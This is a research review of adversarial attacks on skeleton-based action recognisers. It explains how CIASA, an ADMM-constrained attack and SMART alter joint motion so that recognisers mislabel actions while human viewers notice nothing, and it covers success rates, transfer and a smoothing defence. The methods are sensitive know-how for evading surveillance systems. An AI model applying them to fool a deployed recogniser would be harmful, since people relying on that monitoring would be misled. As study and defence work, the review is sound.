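# Imperceptible adversarial attacks on skeleton-based action recognition: fooling the recogniser while keeping the motion natural

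## Skeleton-based action recognition and how it is attacked

Skeleton-based action recognition identifies what a person is doing, such as drinking, falling or hugging someone, using only the changing positions of the body's joints. Developers use it in surveillance, driving, medical care and human-computer interaction. The trained model that labels the action is called a recogniser. An adversarial attack slightly changes the joint positions to make the recogniser give the wrong label. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019) presented the first such attack.

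Attacks of this kind began with images, where tiny changes to thousands of pixels can go unnoticed. Changes to human motion are harder to hide, because people quickly notice a trembling elbow or a shin that changes length. Most research since 2019 has therefore tried to fool the recogniser while keeping the motion natural.

### From a body to an array of numbers

A skeleton sequence records a motion as the 3D positions of a fixed set of joints in every frame, stored as an array indexed by frame, joint and coordinate. *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced a dataset with 25 joints. Five lie along the middle of the body (three on the spine, then the neck and head), and each side has a shoulder, elbow, wrist, hand, fingertip, thumb, hip, knee, ankle and foot. Recognisers often use 64 frames per clip, so one person's action is represented by 64 × 25 × 3 = 4,800 numbers.

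A single pose gives an attacker only 75 coordinates to change. By contrast, an image has thousands of values across which to spread a change, as Wang, He and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*.

Skeletons come from three main sources. Marker-based motion capture tracks small markers on the body with a ring of calibrated cameras. Depth cameras need no markers, and Microsoft's Kinect v2, for example, estimates 25 body landmarks about 30 times a second. Pose-estimation software such as OpenPose finds the joints in ordinary video, often in two dimensions only. Skeletons leave out background, clothing and lighting, which is the main reason for using them instead of video.

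### The main families of recogniser

Some early recognisers used recurrent networks, which read the frames in order and update an internal state at each one. The long short-term memory network, a common variant, adds a memory cell with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. Shahroudy and colleagues gave each body part its own section of that memory because joints in the same part, such as an arm, tend to move together. Other early work arranged the sequence as an image, with time along one axis and joints along the other, and passed it to an image classifier.

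Graph-convolutional networks then became the dominant approach. *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (Yan et al., 2018) introduced ST-GCN, which treats every joint in every frame as a node. Edges follow the bones within a frame and link each joint to itself in the next frame. Each layer recomputes a joint's features as a weighted sum over its neighbours, so after several layers the trunk's features include information about the hand's movement. A final step turns the pooled features into a probability for each action.

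Many later graph networks combine up to four versions of the same recording: joint positions, bone vectors, and the frame-to-frame differences of each. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPath*, tested several of these versions with the recogniser CTR-GCN on the 120-action extension of the NTU data. Accuracy was 84.9% with positions alone, 81.4% with position differences alone, and 88.7% with positions and bones together. Using differences may also make a recogniser easier to attack, since a tremor that barely changes a joint's position can greatly change the difference between two frames.

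Transformers compare every joint and moment directly with every other, so they can relate a hand to a foot without passing information through the spine. *BikeActions* (2026) attributes the field's move towards transformers and hybrids to the difficulty graph networks have with such distant pairs. Newer designs include state-space models such as *TSkel-Mamba* (2025). *SkeletonAgent* (2025) uses a language model during training to supply cues that separate similar actions.

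Recognisers are usually compared on the cross-subject test of NTU60, a dataset of 60 actions, where they train on 20 people and are tested on 20 others. ST-GCN scores 81.5%. *MoSk* (Chen, Kim and Do, 2026) pre-trained a transformer on about 1.47 million unlabelled clips and reached 94.1%, or 98.7% when the test changes the camera angle instead of the people. The highest cross-subject score so far came from better skeletons. *Skarimva* (Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif, 2026) re-triangulated the joints in the NTU videos from several cameras and trained an existing graph network on the result, which raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 97.5% and removed more than half of its errors. Attackers have mostly targeted slightly older recognisers. In 2019 they attacked ST-GCN, and in 2026 they attacked models such as SkateFormer, a 2024 transformer that scores 93.5%.

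### Adversarial motions and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. In attacks on skeleton-based recognition, the original recording is called the source motion, the altered one the adversarial motion, and the recogniser under attack the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives the label the attacker chose. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends heavily on that choice. Wang and colleagues could get overhead clapping labelled as raising two hands with hardly any visible change, but found it much harder to get running labelled as squatting without anyone noticing. The success rate is the share of attacked motions for which the attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues attacked only motions that the victim already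 labelled correctly, so the victim's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate.

The adversarial motion has to stay close to the original, or the attacker could simply substitute a different action. Two norms are standard for measuring the size of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker moves all 4,800 coordinates of a clip by 1 mm, the l-infinity norm is 1 mm and the l2 norm is about 69 mm. If the attacker instead moves one coordinate of one wrist by 69 mm in a single frame, both norms are 69 mm. The two changes are equally large under the l2 norm, but an l-infinity limit of 1 mm permits only the first, fainter one. Neither norm accounts for time, so a body shifted 1 mm to the left throughout the clip gets the same score as one that flickers 1 mm left and right on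 alternate frames.

### One gradient attack, step by step

The plainest way to find an adversarial motion is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, devised for images. It also goes by the name basic iterative method, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that some researchers count it as projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the update as

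$$x'_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\left\{x'_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x'_i, y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x'_0 = x$$

Here x is the source motion, y its true label, α the size of one step and ε the l-infinity limit. On a skeleton sequence it works like this:

1. Feed the current motion to the victim and read off the probability of each action.
2. Compute the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the true label falls.
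3. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss would change if each joint coordinate moved slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the motion changes.
4. Keep only the sign of each of these values, plus or minus, and move every coordinate by α in that direction.
5. Pull back any coordinate that now lies further than ε from where it started.
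6. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the label changes.

Suppose a wrist is 1,200 mm above the floor, the step size α is 1 mm and the limit ε is 10 mm. If the sign of the gradient stays positive, the attack raises the wrist to 1,210 mm in ten steps and keeps it there. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the desired label and subtracts each step instead of adding it.

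Because step 4 keeps only the sign of the gradient, a coordinate that hardly affects the label moves as far as one that decides it. Nothing in the formula ties a joint to its position in the next frame or keeps a forearm at a constant length. The resulting noise looks like faint grain in a photograph, but it makes every joint of a moving body shake slightly. The attacks of the following years mostly add terms or constraints to suppress this shaking.

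### What the attacker can see

I-FGSM uses the victim model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's architecture and weights. A researcher testing a model is more likely to have this white-box access than an intruder attacking a deployed system.

Without it, an attacker can build or borrow another recogniser as a surrogate, run the white-box attack on that, and submit the result to the victim in the hope that it transfers. Wang and colleagues suspect that transfer works when the two models have similar boundaries between actions. Their surrogates and victims were also trained on the same dataset, which an outsider may not have.

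In a hard-label black-box attack, the attacker can submit motions to the victim recogniser but sees only the predicted label, not probabilities or gradients. The attack in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) works in this setting. It takes its direction from a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic motion, and queries the victim only to determine when to stop.

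No-box access is the most restrictive. The attacker cannot inspect the victim model or query it while preparing the attack. In the strictest version, the attacker also has no labelled training data, only unlabelled motions.

### Why people notice

In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson attached small lights to actors' joints and filmed them so that only the lights showed. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* describes how adults vividly saw a person walking, dancing or cycling in about a dozen moving dots, but recognised nothing in a single still frame. They took about 200 milliseconds to recognise a walker.

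A skeleton sequence on a screen is nearly Johansson's film with lines drawn between the dots. Viewers can pick up a person's sex, intentions and emotional state from such a display, according to the meta-analysis *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which also reports that two-day-old babies prefer biological to non-biological motion. Nikolaus Troje's *Decomposing biological motion* (2002) found that walkers' movements carried more information about their sex than the body proportions those movements revealed.

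*Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations* cites patients who can recognise a point-light figure despite severe trouble seeing motion in general, which suggests that viewers rely on the form of the body as well as its movement. If so, an attacker would have to keep both the poses and the movement plausible.

These experiments make it likely that viewers are hard to fool, but none of them measured whether people can spot a wrist that is 5 mm out of place. Only tests on attacked motions can establish how hard viewers are to fool. Such tests can measure two properties. Imperceptibility is the degree to which people fail to notice the attack. Naturalness is the degree to which a motion looks like one a real person would make, whether or not it matches the source.

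### The datasets and their noise

Whether viewers can see an attack depends on how much the skeletons jittered in the original data. Five datasets recur in this research.

| Dataset | Recording | Size | Labels | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDM05 | Motion capture | 2,337 sequences, 5 people | 130 actions, usually merged into 65 | Low |
| MHAD | Motion capture | 659 sequences, 12 people | 11 actions | Low |
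| NTU60 | Kinect v2, 25 joints | 56,880 sequences, 40 people | 60 actions | Visible jitter, misplaced joints |
| Kinetics skeletons | OpenPose on YouTube videos, 18 joints in 2D | 260,232 sequences | 400 actions | Heavy jitter and tracking errors |
| 100STYLE | Motion capture, 23 joints | Long takes cut into segments | 100 styles of movement | Very low |

Marker-based motion capture is much more accurate than a Kinect. *Validity and Reliability of Kinect v2 for Quantifying Upper Body Kinematics* puts the error of a marker-based system at 0.15 mm for a still marker and under 2 mm for a moving one. For Kinect sensors, *Portable, open-source solutions for estimating wrist position during reaching* cites average errors of 2 to 3 cm at the joints of the arm, and *Stability of Kinect for range of motion analysis in static stretching exercises* cites 5 to 7 cm for hands and feet. The Kinect's error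 also fluctuates, so it could hide a tremor that a steady error would not. *Comparing a Portable Motion Analysis System against the Gold Standard* found that knee angles from a Kinect v2 varied more from frame to frame during a jump than those from motion capture. An attack that shakes a hand by 1 cm could therefore go unnoticed in a Kinect recording, but the shake would be at least five times the error of a marker-based system.

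When planning their tests with human viewers, Wang and colleagues left out the Kinetics skeletons because people comparing two motions side by side could not pick out the attack amid the jitter. They kept NTU60 out of the viewer tests for the same reason. Another drawback of Kinetics is that Zhou and colleagues' recogniser scores only 40.0% on it, compared with 93.0% on NTU60, so it misclassifies most of the Kinetics motions even before an attack.

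Chang and colleagues argue that noisy data has let the field overlook how much damage its attacks do, and that the damage will become visible as skeleton data improves. The gains Bermuth and colleagues made with ordinary cameras and existing software suggest that cleaner skeletons are achievable. How clean the data must be is a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues trusted HDM05 for their viewer tests, while Chang and colleagues rate both it and NTU60 as lower in quality than 100STYLE. But 100STYLE has a weakness as a test of action recognition, because its labels name styles of movement rather than actions. A recogniser trained on it has to distinguish between styles, so a fairly small change in style may be enough to change its prediction.

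## The first attacks, 2019 to 2020: small joint displacements and body constraints

The first attacks on skeleton recognisers kept every change below a fixed size, a rule borrowed from image attacks. The rule relies on redundant values, which are plentiful in an image but few in a skeleton. Wang and colleagues say a pose has fewer than 100 degrees of freedom (values that can vary independently). Fixing bone lengths lowers that number further, from 75 to 51 for an NTU skeleton with 24 bones.

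Low redundancy also makes changes easier to see. A single displaced joint stands out against the rest of the body, and if the attacker moves several joints together in one frame, that frame stands out against its neighbours. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, observe that attackers compensated for the low redundancy by changing the motion over time, which gives them thousands of values to adjust. But changes that differ from frame to frame can show up as jitter, and limiting the size of the changes doesn't prevent this.

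### The same centimetre, shaken or swayed

Suppose an attacker may move a wrist by up to 1 cm in a recording made at 30 frames per second. The acceleration this adds at frame t depends on three successive displacements d:

$$a_t = \frac{d_{t+1} - 2d_t + d_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}, \qquad \Delta t = \tfrac{1}{30}\ \text{s}$$

If the wrist alternates between 1 cm too high and 1 cm too low from frame to frame, the second difference of its displacement is 4 cm. At 30 frames per second, this adds an acceleration of 0.04 × 900 = 36 m/s², nearly four times gravity. If the displacement instead follows a one-second sine wave with the same 1 cm peak, the added acceleration peaks at (2π)² × 0.01, or about 0.4 m/s². Both changes satisfy an l-infinity limit of 1 cm. The l2 norm of the alternating displacement is only 1.4 times larger than that of the sine wave, although its peak acceleration is about 90 times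 larger.

The tremor repeats 15 times a second, far more often than normal arm movements do. The literature review *The Use of Inertial Measurement Units* cites a finding that the acceleration power of the upper body lies between 0.5 and 5 cycles per second.

The direction of a joint displacement matters as well as its timing. On a forearm 25 cm long, moving the wrist 1 cm along the bone changes its length by 4%, while moving it 1 cm sideways changes the length by less than 0.1%. In *Obscuring Length Changes During Animated Motion*, Harrison, Rensink and van de Panne showed people a two-segment arm moving on a screen. Viewers who knew what to look for could detect a length change of 2.7%. When they had to count something else at the same time, the threshold rose to about 10%, and to about 20% for a slowly shrinking arm.

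### CIASA, step by step

Liu and colleagues designed their 2019 attack, the Constrained Iterative Attack for Skeleton Actions (CIASA), to control bone lengths, jitter and implausible poses as well as the size of the change. It is a white-box, targeted attack, and its victim was ST-GCN. The attack searches for joint positions that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CIASA}} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{smooth} + \mathcal{L}_{adv})$$

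with λ set to 10. Each round goes as follows:

1. Feed the current motion to the victim and compute the prediction loss, which falls as the probability of the target label rises.
2. Compute the smoothness loss from the joints' accelerations.
3. Compute the plausibility loss from a second network, the discriminator.
4. Move the joints in the direction that lowers the total. CIASA uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each coordinate to its recent gradients, where I-FGSM moves every coordinate equally far. The same update also trains the discriminator.
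5. Pull back any coordinate that lies more than ε from its place in the source motion.
6. Restore the original bone lengths.

In step 6, the attack works outwards from the root of the skeleton. At each joint, it keeps the bone's new direction but slides the joint along it until the bone is the right length, then moves every joint beyond it by the same amount. If an elbow is 1 cm too far from the shoulder, the attack moves the elbow, forearm and hand back 1 cm together. These corrections can add up along a limb, and because they come after step 5, a hand or foot can end up outside the displacement limit.

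The smoothness loss uses the second difference from the wrist example. The printed formula sums the accelerations rather than their magnitudes, so an upward jolt would cancel a downward one and the alternate-frame tremor would score close to zero. Liu and colleagues presumably penalised the magnitudes in practice, since their pictures show a steadier skeleton with the term than without it.

To keep poses plausible, CIASA borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce fakes while a discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. In CIASA, the attack takes the generator's place. The discriminator is a small network that takes a table of the angles between the major bones in a single frame, excluding fingers and toes. It outputs a number D between 0 and 1, where 1 means real, and the penalty on the attack is (D − 1)². The real skeletons are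 unrelated to the source motion, so the penalty favours poses that some person might adopt, even if the person in the source motion did not.

The weakness of this design is that the discriminator receives one frame at a time, so a sequence of plausible poses can still shake. *SMART* (2019), an early version of Wang and colleagues' paper, argues that the design therefore ignores the dynamics and cannot guarantee an imperceptible attack.

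Liu and colleagues also attacked the legs of a "drink water" motion with the spatial constraints switched off, and the bones changed length arbitrarily. Restoring the lengths still left unnatural poses, but adding the discriminator produced realistic ones. ST-GCN misclassified all three versions as "jump up", so the success rate alone would not have distinguished the unnatural motions from the realistic one.

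### Three modes of attack

In CIASA's basic mode, every joint may move and all have the same limit. Liu and colleagues chose as the target whichever label the victim considered least likely, which should be the hardest to reach. Success rates were high even at small limits:

| Displacement limit ε | NTU, new people | NTU, new camera angle | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 89.4% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
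| 0.008 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.012 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

ST-GCN tended to rank the same label last for many different actions, so these figures cover fewer targets than the number of actions suggests.

It is hard to say how far the joints moved. Liu and colleagues equate an ε of 0.02 with one-twentieth of the average skeleton's height, which would be 8.5 cm on a person 1.7 m tall. But a Kinect records positions in metres, and if the NTU coordinates kept that unit, 0.02 is only 2 cm. A shift of 8.5 cm would be much easier to notice.

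The localised mode changes only a chosen group of joints. When the attack could change only the leg joints and ε was raised to 0.08, ST-GCN labelled a "cheer up" motion as "kicking" with 93.2% confidence. Liu and colleagues also divided the body into four regions and attacked each separately with ε at 0.04. On new people, success ranged from 61.3% to 93.3% across regions. They attribute the higher rates to regions in the upper body, where most of the movement in NTU takes place. Recognisers evidently use joints that matter little to the action, and *Bones of Contention* (2025) later found that replacing such joints could fool them.

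The advanced mode gives joints further down a limb more freedom. In Liu and colleagues' example, the limits were 0.01 at the hips, 0.05 at the knees, 0.15 at the ankles and 0.25 at the feet. ST-GCN again classified the cheering as "kicking", with 96.1% confidence. The researchers concede that the change is noticeable but call it semantically imperceptible, arguing that people judge cheering by the arms, so smooth extra leg movement should not arouse suspicion.

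The experiments by Harrison and colleagues partly support the argument, since their viewers missed large changes when attending to something else. However, someone checking a recording for tampering would have reason to look at the legs. The attack also gave the feet plenty of room to move and aimed for the label "kicking", so the altered motion may have looked a little like a kick, and the recogniser may have been partly right.

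### Transfer and rendered video

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues tried motions made against ST-GCN on 2s-AGCN, a graph network that learns which joints to connect and combines joint positions with bone vectors. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 11.8%. The version using only bone vectors dropped most, from 93.2% to 6.8%. The attack preserves bone lengths but changes bone directions. These figures count any change of label, so they do not establish that 2s-AGCN predicted the label the attacker chose.

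Such strong transfer looks unusual compared with later work. *TASAR* (2024) tested many combinations of recognisers and datasets. Its attack, built specifically to transfer, averaged 35.5%, which was 23.4 points higher than the best earlier skeleton attack. Liu and colleagues tested one surrogate on one dataset, and the surrogate and target were both graph networks.

They also tested whether an attack still worked after the motion was turned into video. They used computer graphics to render adversarial motions from the advanced mode as realistic footage, with varied bodies, clothes, backgrounds and lighting. Pose-estimation software called VNect then recovered skeletons from the footage, and ST-GCN classified them. It labelled one throw "back pain", which was wrong but was not the attack's target label.

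Across 240 sequences, ST-GCN's accuracy was 53.3% on footage of the source motions and 38.9% on footage of the adversarial ones. Its usual accuracy on this test is 88.3%, so the rendering and pose estimation lowered it by 35 points and the attack lowered it by a further 14. The attack therefore remained partly effective after rendering and pose estimation.

Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that a person could imitate an adversarial motion in front of a camera, but nobody performed one. Tanaka and colleagues consider this almost infeasible because the person would have to coordinate every joint perfectly throughout the motion. Their own attack changes only the apparent lengths of the bones.

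### Limits on bones, angles and speed

*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes another early attack. In its example, someone kicks a person in view of a surveillance camera, but the recogniser reports "drinking water". A human who later inspects the skeletons should see nothing odd and conclude that the system made an ordinary mistake.

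Where CIASA repairs the skeleton after every step, Zheng and colleagues made the body's limits part of the optimisation. They worried that realignment could undo some of the change the attack had just found. They also pointed out that CIASA places no limit on joint angles. Their attack has three limits, which apply in every frame:

- Each bone's length may change by at most 1 to 3%.
- Each joint angle may change by at most 0.1 to 0.2 radians, or about 6 to 12 degrees.
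- Each joint's speed, measured from one frame to the next, may change by at most about 10%.

The usual formula for an angle uses the arccosine function, whose gradient becomes enormous when a limb is nearly straight. For the angle limit, Zheng and colleagues therefore replaced it with an upper bound on the change in angle, which divides each joint's displacement by the length of the neighbouring bone and adds up the results. For instance, moving a wrist 1 cm at the end of a 25 cm forearm adds 0.04 radians to the bound at the elbow.

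To find a motion that fools the victim within these limits, they used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. Let B, J and S hold the amounts by which the current motion exceeds the bone, angle and speed limits, with zero wherever it complies. The attack works with

$$\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{L} + \langle\lambda, B\rangle + \langle\nu, J\rangle + \langle\omega, S\rangle + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(\|B\|^2 + \|J\|^2 + \|S\|^2\right)$$

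where L is low when the victim gives the wrong label with confidence. The multipliers λ, ν and ω act as prices on each violation. The attack alternates between two moves. It first adjusts the joints to lower the total at current prices, then raises the price of every limit still exceeded, by β times the excess. Early on, the motion fools the victim but breaks the limits badly. Prices then climb until complying becomes worthwhile, and the process settles after about 200 adjustments of the joints.

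None of the three limits restricts acceleration directly. For example, an attack could shake a hand moving at 1 m/s, or 33 mm per frame, by shifting it 5 mm to one side and then the other on successive frames. This would raise the hand's speed by only 4% and barely change the bone lengths and angles, so it would satisfy all three limits, but it would add 18 m/s² of acceleration.

### What the limits achieved

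Zheng and colleagues attacked two recognisers, 2s-AGCN and a convolutional network called HCN. With β at 1, the untargeted attack succeeded every time on NTU, with average bone-length changes between 1.5 and 1.9%. Their comparison with the Carlini and Wagner attack, an image method that looks for the smallest change in l2 norm, is more revealing. Both attacks always fooled HCN on the camera-angle test, but they altered the body very differently:

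| Attack on HCN | l2 norm | Bone length | Joint angle (upper bound) | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.278 | 4.67% | 0.241 rad | 13.0% |
| ADMM, β = 1 | 0.330 | 1.92% | 0.099 rad | 1.65% |

The ADMM attack made the larger change by the usual measure but distorted the bones and angles less than half as much. Minimising the size of the change can therefore produce a more distorted skeleton.

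Targeted attacks were harder to keep within the limits. On the same test, targeted attacks on one of the recognisers succeeded 99.7% of the time, and bone changes averaged 3.2%. Raising β to 10 enforced the limits more strictly, and success fell to 22.3%. On Kinetics, targeted success against HCN fell from 90.2% to 17.2% as β increased. Success against 2s-AGCN stayed above 98%, but the attacks changed the bones by about 5%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the Kinetics results to the number of actions, since Kinetics has 400 and NTU has 60.

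The attack transferred poorly to other models. Motions made to fool one HCN model fooled a second HCN model 25 to 33% of the time and 2s-AGCN 16 to 22% of the time, even though Zheng and colleagues loosened the limits to improve transfer.

### Noise and smoothing as a defence

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs no retraining. It makes 50 copies of an incoming motion, adds random Gaussian noise to each, smooths them over five or seven neighbouring frames, and adds up the recogniser's scores for the copies. The smoothing relies on neighbouring frames of a real motion being very similar.

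Against untargeted attacks, HCN recovered to about 62% accuracy on the camera-angle test and 51% on new people, compared with 91.1% and 86.5% on unattacked motions. 2s-AGCN recovered to between 40 and 51%. Targeted attacks were generally easier to undo, with HCN reaching 79.4% in the best case. Since smoothing helped, the attack may have relied partly on rapid changes between frames, the kind most likely to look like jitter, although the added noise may account for some of the recovery. Zheng and colleagues do not report an attack designed to survive the smoothing.

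Adding noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee. If the most common label among the noisy copies has a probability of at least p_A and every other label at most p_B, no change with an l2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The recoveries above used a σ of 0.01 or 0.02. Even if 99% of the copies agreed, a σ of 0.01 would guarantee a radius of only about 0.023, less than a tenth of the size of the attacks on HCN, so those recoveries came with no useful guarantee. By training HCN on noisy motions, Zheng and colleagues could certify about half of its answers at a radius of 0.5, at a cost of 10 to 20% in ordinary accuracy.

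### Judging by eye

Both papers describe their changes as hard or impossible to perceive, but neither team tested this with viewers. Liu and colleagues relied on pictures of selected frames as evidence, and Zheng and colleagues relied on pictures and videos.

Research on animation offers only a rough check. An average bone-length change of 1.9% is below the 2.7% that attentive viewers could detect in the animated arm, but the targeted attacks exceed that threshold. A few bones may also stretch far more than the average, and a bone whose length fluctuates rapidly may be easier to spot than one whose length changes gradually. Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, found that viewers could also detect errors added to the motion of human jumps, and noticed added accelerations more readily than added decelerations.

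Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998), in *Perception of Human Motion with Different Geometric Models*, found that viewers noticed changes in motion more easily on a solid body than on a stick figure. Both attack papers show stick figures. Wang and colleagues also considered their datasets, NTU and Kinetics, too jittery for viewer tests. When they showed viewers CIASA's motions using cleaner motion-capture data, viewers missed the attack in 90% of trials when it targeted ST-GCN, but in only 32 to 49% when it targeted two other recognisers.

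## Matching acceleration, 2021: SMART and the first tests with human viewers

Those viewer tests come from the 2021 paper in which Wang and colleagues presented their own attack, the Skeletal Motion Action Recognition Attack (SMART). SMART is designed to keep the acceleration the same as in the source motion, whereas CIASA is designed to reduce it. SMART also sets no fixed limit on how far a joint may move.

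### The loss

Like the Carlini and Wagner attack, SMART looks for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. It differs in how it measures the change, since it gives extra weight to the kinds of change that viewers are likely to notice. The attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.4\,L_c + 0.6\,L_p$$

The classification loss L_c falls as the victim's prediction approaches the attacker's goal. The perceptual loss L_p is zero for the source motion and grows as the altered motion departs from it. Starting from the source motion, the attack uses the Adam optimiser to adjust the joints for up to 300 rounds. On the graphics cards Wang and colleagues used, each round took 0.1 to 0.74 seconds, so 300 rounds against the slowest victim, 2s-AGCN, would take almost four minutes.

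The perceptual loss combines a dynamics term and a bone-length term:

$$L_p = 0.3\,l_{dyn} + 0.7\,l_{bl}$$

$$l_{dyn} = 0.6\,\|q-\hat q\|_2^2 + 0.4\,\|\ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\|_2^2, \qquad l_{bl} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|B(q_i)-B(\hat q_i)\|_2^2$$

Here q is the source motion, q̂ the altered one, and two dots mark acceleration. M is the number of frames, and B lists the lengths of the 24 bones in one frame. The bone term compares lengths frame by frame because tracking errors make bones change length even in the original recordings. The target for each bone is therefore its length in the same frame of the source.

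The weights multiply out to 0.40 for the label, 0.42 for bone lengths, 0.108 for positions and 0.072 for accelerations. The acceleration weight is small but enough to penalise a tremor. With acceleration measured per frame, the dynamics term penalises the wrist from the earlier example about 23 times as much for shaking as for swaying. The position term alone would penalise shaking only twice as much.

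The 2019 draft, *SMART*, also gave the joints of the spine twice the weight of the others, because jitter in the torso harmed a motion's naturalness more than jitter elsewhere. The published formula omits these weights. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2022), some of whom also worked on *SMART*, report in *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* that changes to the spine are both easier to see and less effective at fooling a recogniser.

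### Why acceleration, and why not velocity

Wang and colleagues tried matching position and its first four derivatives (velocity, acceleration, jerk and snap). Matching position, acceleration and snap together gave good results, but snap added too little to justify the extra computation, so they dropped it. Matching consecutive derivatives, such as position, velocity and acceleration, over-constrained the search.

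They do not explain why, but the reason may be that limiting the changes in position and acceleration also limits the change in velocity. If the attack makes a joint sway with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, the change in its position peaks at A, the change in velocity at Aω and the change in acceleration at Aω². The peak velocity change is the geometric mean of the other two peaks, so it is small when they are small. A separate velocity term would penalise the same sway again and leave the attack less room to change the label.

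Matching acceleration also differs from smoothing the motion. Someone who jumps accelerates sharply at take-off and again on landing. A smoothing term penalises this acceleration even before the attack changes anything, so the optimiser can reduce the term by flattening the jump. SMART's acceleration term is zero for the unaltered jump, so flattening the jump would raise the loss.

The SMART paper supports its claim that smoothing dampens jumps by citing *Spatio-temporal Manifold Learning for Human Motions via Long-horizon Modeling* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2019), which trained a neural network to generate human motion. The citation is weak support, because the 2019 paper used a smoothing term itself and found that it penalised large accelerations without overly damping the motion. However, the network also had to reproduce real motions accurately, which would have counteracted any flattening.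 An attack that relied on smoothing alone would not have that requirement.

### Three goals

SMART has three versions of the classification loss. The simplest, the anything-but attack, is untargeted and maximises the cross-entropy (a standard measure of mismatch) between the victim's original prediction and its new one.

The anything-but-N attack is designed to push the true label out of the victim model's top N predictions. It suits systems that return several candidate actions. The attack maximises the entropy of the model's output, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible across all the labels, instead of pushing against each of the top predictions separately. It stops once the true label has dropped out of the top N.

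The specified attack is targeted, and its loss falls as the victim model assigns more probability to the chosen label. Wang and colleagues picked these labels at random, so many had little in common with the source motion.

### Success with full access

The white-box tests covered five victims. Four were graph networks: ST-GCN, AS-GCN, DGNN and 2s-AGCN. The fifth, HRNN, is a recurrent network that processes the body part by part. The average success rates were:

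| Goal | HDM05 | MHAD | NTU60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 98.84% | 96.65% | 97.9% |
| True label outside the top 3 | 92.34% | 72.47% | 97.12% |
| True label outside the top 5 | 86.93% | 59.84% | 94.21% |
| Label chosen at random | 80.15% | 71.64% | 89.73% |

The top-5 figure for MHAD is low partly because the dataset has only 11 labels, and the attack has to push the true one down to sixth place or lower. The averages for randomly chosen labels combine very different results for the attacked models. DGNN and 2s-AGCN gave the chosen label more than 96% of the time on every dataset, while HRNN did so only 49 to 67% of the time.

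Some of the wrong labels were far from the original action. HRNN often confused turning left with walking sideways to the right, and 2s-AGCN confused standing up with putting on a shoe. None of these recognisers had a defence. When Chang and colleagues later protected newer recognisers with randomised smoothing, SMART's average success rate on 100STYLE was 34%.

### Uneven transfer

Wang and colleagues also tested SMART on NTU60 without access to the victim model. Motions made against 2s-AGCN fooled DGNN, AS-GCN and another recogniser, SGN, about 98% of the time. The same method fooled MS-G3D, also a graph network, only 3.08% of the time. Motions made against DGNN or AS-GCN fooled 2s-AGCN about 91% of the time, but the success rates between DGNN and AS-GCN were only 7% and 11%.

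Pushing the true label out of the top five improved transfer slightly for every pair of recognisers tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that a motion that is ambiguous to one recogniser is likely to be ambiguous to a similar one. They speculate that the boundaries between actions in 2s-AGCN overlap with those in both DGNN and AS-GCN, but that the boundaries in DGNN and AS-GCN overlap little with each other.

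Later results make transfer look even less predictable. When Diao and colleagues used HRNN as the surrogate, SMART fooled MS-G3D on NTU60 99.3% of the time, although 2s-AGCN had been almost useless as a surrogate there. Success also depended on the dataset. Motions made against 2s-AGCN fooled SGN 97.75% of the time on NTU60 and 0.41% on HDM05, but they fooled MS-G3D 3.1% of the time on NTU60 and 88.7% on HDM05. An attacker therefore cannot choose a surrogate from the victim's design alone.

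Targeted attacks rarely transferred. In tests by Diao and colleagues, success rates were below 4% except for two near 30%. When the victim model misclassified a motion, its wrong label often differed from the surrogate's.

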